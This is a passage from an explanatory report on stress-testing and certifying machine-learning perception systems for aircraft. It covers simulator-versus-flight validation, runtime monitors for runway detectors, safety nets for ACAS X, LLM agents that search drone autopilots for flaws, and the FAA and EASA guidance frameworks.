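These results are a reason to be cautious about failures found only in X-Plane. If Xwing's detector had been trained mostly on other images, some of its 571 misses might be due to how X-Plane renders a scene rather than to the angle or distance of the approach. Testers could check by rendering the same approaches in all five tools. A miss that occurs in every tool probably comes from the geometry, while one that occurs only in X-Plane may come from the rendering.

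Virtual globes cannot simulate clouds or changing weather and offer little support for night scenes, so the check can use only the two flight simulators for those conditions. All five sources are also synthetic and may share the same faults. Pagetti and colleagues tried a detector on a real cockpit video of a landing at Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset, but they give no score.

### Which runway incursions to fly

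Testers can stage some runway incursions for real, as Honeywell did to demonstrate its cockpit warnings. In the go-around scenario, height is the main safety margin. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots on a 3-degree path descends about 12 feet a second. If a truck enters the runway 20 seconds before the planned touchdown, the aircraft is still at about 250 feet. It reaches the 16-second deadline at 200 feet. If the safety pilot waits until 150 feet to take over, the system has 4 more seconds to respond, which is enough for testers to tell a late command from no command.

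The two reasons for which Chambers and colleagues left out drone tests, danger and lack of control over the conditions, also apply here. They suggest a division like this:

| Variant | Where to test it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An empty truck stands on a closed runway by day | In flight | The pilot can abandon the approach early |
| A remote-controlled truck waits at the hold-short line, or crosses it 20 seconds before touchdown | In flight | The aircraft is still at about 250 feet |
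| Low sun shines into the camera | In flight | Testers can predict the sun's position, though each clear evening allows only a few approaches |
| An airliner stops on the runway | In simulation, with a few flights towards a small parked aircraft | Borrowing an airliner is expensive |
| A truck enters less than 16 seconds before touchdown | In simulation | The aircraft is already below 200 feet |
| A truck crosses in front of the aircraft after touchdown | In simulation | A mistake could cause a collision |
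| Fog covers the runway | In simulation, with real images from a camera on the ground | Nobody can order fog, and descending through it towards an obstacle is dangerous |

An automatic altitude floor could back up the safety pilot, but it might spoil the test. With a floor at 150 feet and $\beta$ at 0.01 per foot, the escape command would already have a weight of about 61% when the aircraft passed 200 feet, so the aircraft would be starting to climb whether or not the landing system had detected the truck. Raising $\beta$ to 0.1 per foot would reduce the weight to less than 1%, but the takeover would be more abrupt.

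### Checking the simulator with a flown subset

No pilot can fly a simulated run exactly, so testers get a better comparison if they fly the approach first, record the path, the light and the truck's movements, and then simulate that flight. LARD's tools can already render a recorded flight path. At six images a second, a 90-second approach gives 540 pairs of real and rendered images. The aircraft's position is the same in both images of a pair, so any difference in the network's outputs must come from the images.

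The flown approaches must include conditions in which the system passed in simulation, because only these can reveal hidden failures. If testers choose them at random from the same mix of conditions as the simulated runs, they can also correct the simulated failure rate:

$$\hat P = \hat P_{\text{sim}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f_{\text{air}}(x_j) - f_{\text{sim}}(x_j)\big)$$

Suppose the system fails in 12% of 10,000 simulated runs. Testers then fly 40 approaches and simulate each one afterwards. Thirty pass both times, five fail both times, one fails only in simulation, and four fail only in the air. The correction is (4 − 1)/40, or 7.5 percentage points, so the estimated failure rate rises to 19.5%. With only 40 flights, this estimate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

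Agreement in all 40 pairs would not prove much more, because by the 3/$n$ bound the simulator could still be wrong in up to 7.5% of cases.

Testers can learn more from each flight by comparing times instead of passes and failures. Suppose the go-around command comes an average of 0.6 seconds later in the air than in simulation, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds between flights. Forty flights are enough to measure the average delay to within about 0.16 seconds. Testers can then subtract 0.6 seconds from every simulated margin, so a run that passed by 1 second would pass by 0.4. To allow for the variation between flights, they could subtract 1.6 seconds, which is the average delay plus two standard deviations, and the same run would count as a failure.

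This correction applies only to conditions like those flown. A delay measured on clear days is a poor guide to the delay in fog, where the detector may need much longer to pick out a truck. When fog forms, testers can film a parked truck from known distances with the same camera and compare the images with rendered ones. Until they do this, they have no measured basis for trusting a pass in simulated fog, and the operator can keep fog outside the ODD.

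## Conditions that nobody foresaw

Fog, low sun and a truck at the hold-short line are on a test plan because somebody thought of them. The main objection to stress testing is about conditions that nobody thought of. An unforeseen condition, in this sense, is one that neither the designers nor the testers listed, whether or not the training images happen to contain it. The objection runs as follows:

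1. Every test comes from a space of situations that somebody described.
2. An unforeseen condition lies outside that space.
3. A test reveals nothing about how the system behaves outside the space it came from.
4. Therefore, no test campaign can show how the system behaves in an unforeseen condition.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is too strong as it stands.

### How much of the argument survives

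A simulator contains only the objects, weather and movements that somebody programmed, so every simulated test comes from a described space. In real flight, testers choose the airport and the hour but do not control everything the camera records. For example, the aircraft flew over a river with two bridges, which nobody at Daedalean had listed. Flight tests can therefore expose unforeseen conditions, but only by luck. If such a condition comes up once in 1,000 approaches, a campaign of 300 approaches has a 26% chance of encountering it.

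Some unforeseen conditions lie within the described space, because even eight parameters can describe billions of combinations and testers can't have thought about more than a few. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, report an example from the drone autopilot PX4, which steers a drone back out if it strays into a no-fly zone. In a narrow corridor between two zones, leaving one can carry the drone into the other, so it moves back and forth until an operator steps in. A simulator could have produced this case all along, and an automatic search can reach such combinations without anyone imagining them first.

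The premise does hold for anything the simulator cannot produce. For example, a simulator with no model of firefighting foam will never generate a run with foam on the runway, however many runs it performs.

Whether a test reveals anything about untested situations depends on what testers know about the system or person being tested. If a programmed rule treats everything taller than 11 inches as an obstacle, an engineer can predict how it will respond to an object that nobody has listed. An examiner tests a pilot in a limited number of situations and relies on long experience with other pilots to accept that this one will cope with others. For a neural network, testers have neither a readable rule nor much experience with similar networks in service.

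Testers can still measure how quickly errors increase as images become less like the training data. Dario and colleagues altered their runway images in five ways, each at three strengths. Their network was wrong on 20% of the unaltered images. With artificial fog, the error rate rose to 24%, 26% and 29%. With random noise, it rose to 32%, 60% and 82%. The training set contained neither foggy nor noisy images. Testers who had tried only fog would have thought the network robust and could not have predicted the result for noise.

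Testing can therefore reduce the number of unforeseen conditions and show how a system responds to some unfamiliar inputs. But it can't provide a failure rate for the conditions that remain unforeseen, or a guarantee about any of them.

### An autonomous helicopter in the desert

The US Navy already has to judge whether pilots will cope with situations it has not tested. Commanding officers qualify a helicopter pilot only once they trust the pilot's judgement when things do not go to plan. In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, a 2020 study led from the University of Maryland, Costello, Jewell and Xu held an autonomous helicopter to a similar standard. They asked whether existing flight-test methods could support clearing it to choose landing spots in unprepared terrain.

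The aircraft was a modified UH-1 with decision software from Aurora Flight Sciences, where one of the three researchers worked, and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The Navy never certified the aircraft. It flew under an experimental FAA certificate, with a qualified pilot on board who could take over. The paper describes the software's logic as programmed and mentions no learned component, so it is evidence about unforeseen conditions in general but not about how a network responds to them.

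The first six flights, at a Marine base in Virginia, followed a script. The test team set out plastic equipment cases as obstacles and drove a golf cart into the landing zone during some approaches. The helicopter broke off its approach when the cart appeared. It made 33 landings without a safety problem, more than the 25 the study required.

Fifteen flights followed at a base in the Californian desert, where Marines chose the landing zones to suit their own exercise. The helicopter landed itself 46 times, once in a cloud of dust that blocked the crew's view of the ground. But on the first desert flight, it accepted only two of the four landing zones it examined, because the software counted shrubs and tumbleweeds as obstacles. A pilot would have known that the rotor wind would blow many of them away. On a later flight to deliver water to Marines, the pilot had to land manually because the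 zone had too much vegetation for the software.

Marines had marked a landing spot on a dirt runway with sandbags for the pilot. The software treated the sandbags as an obstruction and chose another spot. Testers could easily have simulated this, but the software would have passed, since the contract required it to avoid obstacles. Testers can therefore cover an unforeseen condition and still miss the problem, because the specification is wrong for that condition.

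Costello and colleagues showed the results to senior officers who qualify pilots. The officers all agreed that the system did not meet their threshold, and the researchers concluded that the Navy would not clear it. The same test pilot flew on all 21 flights, so the verdict depends partly on that pilot's opinion of each landing. The researchers also list compound malfunctions among the conditions the software could not handle, but they report no flight with one, so the flight data do not support that claim.

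The 33 scripted landings had not revealed the trouble with tumbleweeds, which supports the objection. But none of the software's decisions in the desert would have been unsafe, because its rule was to reject any spot it could not establish as clear. Costello and colleagues suggest using training images to teach a future system that a thin bush may be acceptable where a small rock is not. This could correct the excessive caution, but engineers could no longer predict the system's response to an unlisted object by reading the rule.

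### Ways of widening the space

Incident records add test conditions that nobody foresaw before they occurred. Since the collision at LaGuardia, any test plan can include a fire truck without a transponder that enters the runway just after an aircraft touches down. But the records come almost entirely from aircraft with human pilots, who would not report a scene that gives them no difficulty, such as the river with two bridges, even though a learned component can fail there.

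Testers who do not know the training data, like the Berkeley team that tested TaxiNet, are less likely to repeat the developers' assumptions. But they still have to define the range of conditions to test, and they can leave some out. The Berkeley team varied six parameters, none of which could put a second aircraft on the runway.

Developers can also keep the test scenarios secret from those who train the network. Paul and colleagues require two separate sets of data for their runway-alignment system, one for the team developing the network and one for the team qualifying it, and neither team may use the other's. This stops developers from training for the test. But both sets have to represent the same agreed operating conditions, so a condition left out of the agreed description will probably be missing from both.

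Language models offer a newer way to extend the list. The system that Liang and colleagues presented in October 2026, called Impossible Mission Finder, looks for flaws in PX4 and in another drone autopilot, ArduPilot. It divides the work among three agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide what to do next:

1. The auditor reads the code that carries out a command, follows its effects through the rest of the program, and proposes a flaw.
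2. The tester writes a simulated flight that should expose the flaw, and runs it.
3. The log analyser reads the record of the flight and decides whether the predicted fault occurred.

The auditor proposed 428 flaws. The system dropped 235 of them before testing because they involved equipment that the simulator did not model, such as camera mounts and winches. The log analyser rejected 46 of the remaining 193 and reported the other 147. Two human experts then excluded 40 false alarms and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 105 previously unknown flaws.

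In one case, PX4 checks a mission against the no-fly zones when the operator uploads it. If the operator later adds a zone across the route, PX4 does not reliably check again, and the drone may fly into the new zone. In another, the operator pauses a mission and the display changes to "hold", but the drone continues towards its next waypoint. An ordinary search could have produced both sequences of commands, but it would have needed a specification that classified the results as failures. The agents wrote a separate specification for each suspected flaw, so they could find kinds of failure that nobody had defined in advance.

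More than half of the proposed flaws could not be tested in the simulator, so language models can suggest conditions outside the described space faster than testers can try them. The log analyser also missed 6 of 25 real faults in a separate test, so some of the 46 rejected proposals may have been real flaws.

A harder problem for learned systems is that the auditor needs readable code. In a preliminary test, GPT-5.4 found a known flaw in all three attempts when the researchers gave it only the relevant pieces of code, but never when they gave it the complete files. A network's weights contain no such pieces. In a landing system, agents could examine the conventional software around the network this way, but for the network itself they could only suggest scenes to try.

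### Recognising unfamiliar conditions in flight

The rival answer to the objection is that a system does not need to work in unforeseen conditions if it can detect them and switch to a safe fallback. A runtime monitor has to trigger the fallback, which on final approach would usually be to hand control to the pilot or go around. Dario and colleagues built three such monitors for their runway detector, each checking for a different sign of trouble.

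The operating-domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and orientation with the approach cone. It needs no image, only measurements from other sensors.

The unfamiliar-input monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixels are). It compares each property with the range found in the training images, excluding the most extreme values. If any property falls outside its range, the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it.

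The model-behaviour monitor checks numbers that the network computes just before its output. During development, the researchers recorded these numbers for correct detections, sorted them into groups and drew a box around each group. If the first number in one group was always between 2 and 3 and the second between −1 and 0, a new detection with the values 2.5 and −0.5 falls inside that group's box and the monitor accepts it. The monitor rejects a detection with the values 2.5 and 1 unless another box contains it.

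### Error rates on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had never seen. They counted the network as wrong if it missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box that did not match the true one closely enough. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Monitors in use | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Errors among accepted images |
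|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the share of images with errors that got through fell from 20.2% to 10.5%. But the monitors also rejected 31.1% of all images when the network was right. Among the images they accepted, the network was still wrong 17.7% of the time, not much less than the 20.2% without monitors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught errors in 8.2% of all images, compared with 9.7% for the monitors.

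The operating-domain monitor did little better than chance at detecting the network's errors, because the network was wrong on 22% of the images outside the approach cone and 20% of those inside. The monitor can still be useful because it enforces a limit on where the system may operate, and an image outside the cone breaks that limit even if the network is right. The model-behaviour monitor was the most selective; the network was wrong on 38% of the images it rejected.

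The altered images are a closer substitute for unforeseen conditions, since the monitors had no examples of them. When Dario and colleagues applied a medium out-of-focus blur, the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected every image. This prevented all the errors, but it also rejected the 58% of images that the network had got right. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of the images. The monitor rejected only 19% of them, and the network was wrong on 31% of those rejected, so the monitor would have done better by rejecting images at random. The four properties presumably changed too little for the monitor to detect the frosted-glass blur reliably.

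The model-behaviour monitor did poorly on altered images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, but the monitor detected errors in only 5%. Noise affects the numbers inside the network as well as its output, so the monitor can fail when the network does.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system. A landing system that went around at the first rejected image would complete hardly any approaches. It could instead wait for several rejections in a row, but this would use some of the time before the 16-second deadline.

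The operating-domain monitor cannot detect another aircraft on the runway, and the other two monitors would probably miss it. An aircraft 20 pixels wide hardly changes the brightness or the number of edges in a large image. If the network still finds the runway correctly, its internal activations may also look normal.

### Checking the output against the shape of the runway

A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. The network that Valentin and colleagues described in 2025 gives a position for each runway corner and a standard deviation for that position's likely error. Training penalizes the network for making a large error while giving a small standard deviation. On ordinary images, the standard deviations were realistic, though they needed to be about 20% larger to match the actual errors. The version the researchers used for their safety check was off by 0.8 pixels on average.

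The estimates are least trustworthy where they matter most. Valentin and colleagues warn that on an unfamiliar image the network may be badly wrong and still report a small uncertainty. They therefore added a check adapted from satellite navigation, where receivers use surplus satellites to detect a faulty signal. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners.
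2. Calculate where the corners should appear from that position.
3. Compare these points with the network's output and divide each difference by its standard deviation.
4. Add up the squares, and reject the output if the total is too large.

Four corners provide eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six of them. The other two are surplus and make the check possible. If the uncertainties are realistic, the chance that a correct output exceeds a threshold $c$ is:

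$$P(\text{total} > c) = e^{-c/2}$$

A 60-second approach at six images a second produces 360 images. If errors in successive images are independent, the check can reject no more than about 3 correct outputs in a million to keep unnecessary go-arounds to one in 1,000 approaches. This requires a threshold of about 25.6, or roughly five standard deviations. With a typical standard deviation of 1 pixel, the check would usually miss errors of less than about 5 pixels. At long range, errors of this size can amount to hundreds of metres.

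The check does well with a large error in one part of the runway. In one image, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. Valentin and colleagues artificially created the same kind of error in all their validation images, and the totals were clearly separate from those of normal outputs. They do not report how many errors the check would miss or how many false alarms it would raise at a given threshold. They also tested only one kind of fault, which they already knew about.

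The check misses the error if all the corners are wrong in the same way. Suppose glare shifts all four corners 5 pixels to the left. The corners would appear in almost the same places if the aircraft were pointing in a slightly different direction, so the total stays small. A parallel runway with the same length and width would also pass, as would an occupied runway.

### Safety nets

For some systems, engineers can remove the unknown inputs. The ACAS X collision-avoidance logic is a table that gives the right advice for each situation, but it is too large for the computers on current aircraft. A neural network can reproduce most of it in much less space, but it makes some mistakes. A safety net is a second, smaller table that lists every input the network gets wrong and the correct advice for each. In flight, the system checks this table first and uses the network only if the input is not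 there.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built safety nets for two simplified versions of ACAS X. The version that tells pilots to turn has about 2.2 million possible inputs, and the one that tells them to climb or descend has about 36 million. They checked the neural networks on every input. The best designs gave the correct advice for at least 97% of the inputs, and a smaller table corrected the rest. Each network and its table together were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for turns, and more than 10 times smaller for climbs and descents.

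The advice is 100% correct, but only for the listed inputs. Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the network on the same inputs, which is reasonable because they wanted it to memorise a known table, not to generalise. Their statement that the system was tested on "every possible scenario" is true only of the points in the table. In the version for turns, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, so the table does not include an intruder at 300. The concept also assumes that every other aircraft broadcasts its position.

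A safety net also reproduces any flaws in the original table. Adaptive stress testing found near mid-air collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, and a perfect copy of those prototypes would have had them too.

Checking every possible input can't work for a camera. Even the tiny taxiing images, with 8 by 16 grey pixels and 256 brightness levels per pixel, have about $10^{308}$ possible versions. No computer could check them all, and nobody has a table with the right answer for each.

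### Stress testing the monitor

A monitor can fail, so testers have to stress test it like the rest of the system. They can define a failure as any run in which the network makes a dangerous error and the monitor accepts it, then search for such runs with the same methods as before. They also have to count false alarms in nominal runs and check that the fallback is safe, because even a necessary go-around can create a new conflict, as happened at Austin.

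Tests of the monitor also cover only conditions that somebody described, so they may miss the ones nobody foresaw. Adding a second monitor to watch the first would only move the problem. Engineers can avoid this by making the monitor simple enough to analyse as well as test. The approach-cone check compares six measurements with fixed limits, so developers can write requirements for it and test it under DO-178C like other conventional software. The geometric check follows from known equations, although it also depends on the network's estimates of its own uncertainty.

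The approach-cone check is the easiest monitor to verify but the least likely to detect something new, because it responds only to the six measurements its designers chose. The unfamiliar-input and model-behaviour monitors can respond to conditions that nobody listed, but their limits come from training data, and engineers can't work out in advance which conditions they will miss. Developers therefore need both kinds, and they still have no measured rate for how often an unforeseen condition would pass all the monitors.

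### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

Regulators have to decide how much of this an applicant must prove. Paul and colleagues, whose 2026 report the FAA sponsored but did not adopt as policy, use a framework called the Overarching Properties. The FAA and NASA are considering it as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. A product must have three properties:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what its users want.
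- **Correctness:** the product does what the description requires "under foreseeable operating conditions".
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Only Correctness mentions operating conditions. The report defines foreseeable conditions as those in which the system is used, including "all known normal and abnormal conditions". In ordinary language, "foreseeable" covers more than "known", since a careful engineer could foresee a hazard that is not yet on any list. Paul and colleagues leave it to the customer, the engineers and the regulator to agree on the conditions, so in practice, what counts as foreseeable depends on how thorough these people are.

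The report applies the framework to the runway-alignment system and examines failures at three levels:

| Level | Failures |
|---|---|
| Whole system | It stops steering, or steers wrongly |
| Camera units | They all stop supplying data, or together supply dangerously misleading data |
| Neural network | It gives a wrong output because of a common disturbance missing from the training data, or gives no output because a filter rejects an unfamiliar image |

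Paul and colleagues rate every failure in the first two rows as catastrophic, including a loss of data. Rejecting unfamiliar images is therefore not a safe fallback on its own. If snow made all three filters reject their images, the aircraft would have no steering correction while moving fast along the runway, and it could not simply climb away as it might on final approach.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because engineers cannot identify which parts of it the requirements do not need. Paul and colleagues instead require developers to identify every way the network could contribute to a dangerous failure and write a requirement to address each one. They concede that it is hard to prove such a list is complete.

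Paul and colleagues also expect the foreseeable conditions to be practically unlimited. A network may therefore give a wrong answer even to an ordinary image if nothing like it was in the training data. They do not consider this a defect of the network, but another part of the system has to catch the error. In their example, this is the alarm for disagreeing cameras. The alarm misses any error that all three networks share, and it may be slow because it waits for ten cycles of disagreement. The report does not specify the length of a cycle, but if a cycle lasted one second, the interval at which the training images were recorded, an aircraft rolling at 100 knots would cover about 500 metres before the alarm went off.

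The report ends with open questions, including how to define an off-nominal image, how to estimate a network's failure probability, how to test whether a dataset is representative, and how to detect the network's failures in flight. The argument for Innocuity relies on detecting those failures, so it is incomplete until somebody works out how to do so.

### What EASA asks for

EASA's current guidance is the second issue of its concept paper. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, developers must set a measurable limit on how much worse the system may perform on new data than on the training data. They must also test the system against its requirements and show that its behaviour is stable and robust throughout the operational design domain, including edge and corner cases. Statistical testing alone does not satisfy these objectives, because no finite set of tests covers every input.

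The learned component does not have to work outside the domain. Dario and colleagues note that EASA also stresses the need to detect out-of-distribution inputs in flight. The guidance therefore combines both answers to the objection: developers demonstrate performance inside a described domain, and monitors detect unfamiliar inputs. The results on runway images suggest that monitoring is much further from being ready.

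EASA's proposed third issue widens the scope from machine learning to artificial intelligence in general and renumbers the objectives. It was still open for comment when Christensen and colleagues wrote in August 2026, so they kept the second issue as their main reference.

Under either approach, developers cannot call another aircraft on the runway unforeseen, even if they exclude it from the network's domain. The river with two bridges could be called unforeseen before Daedalean's flight, but it became a known condition once the developers reported it. Anyone who now seeks approval for a similar system should include it in the tests.
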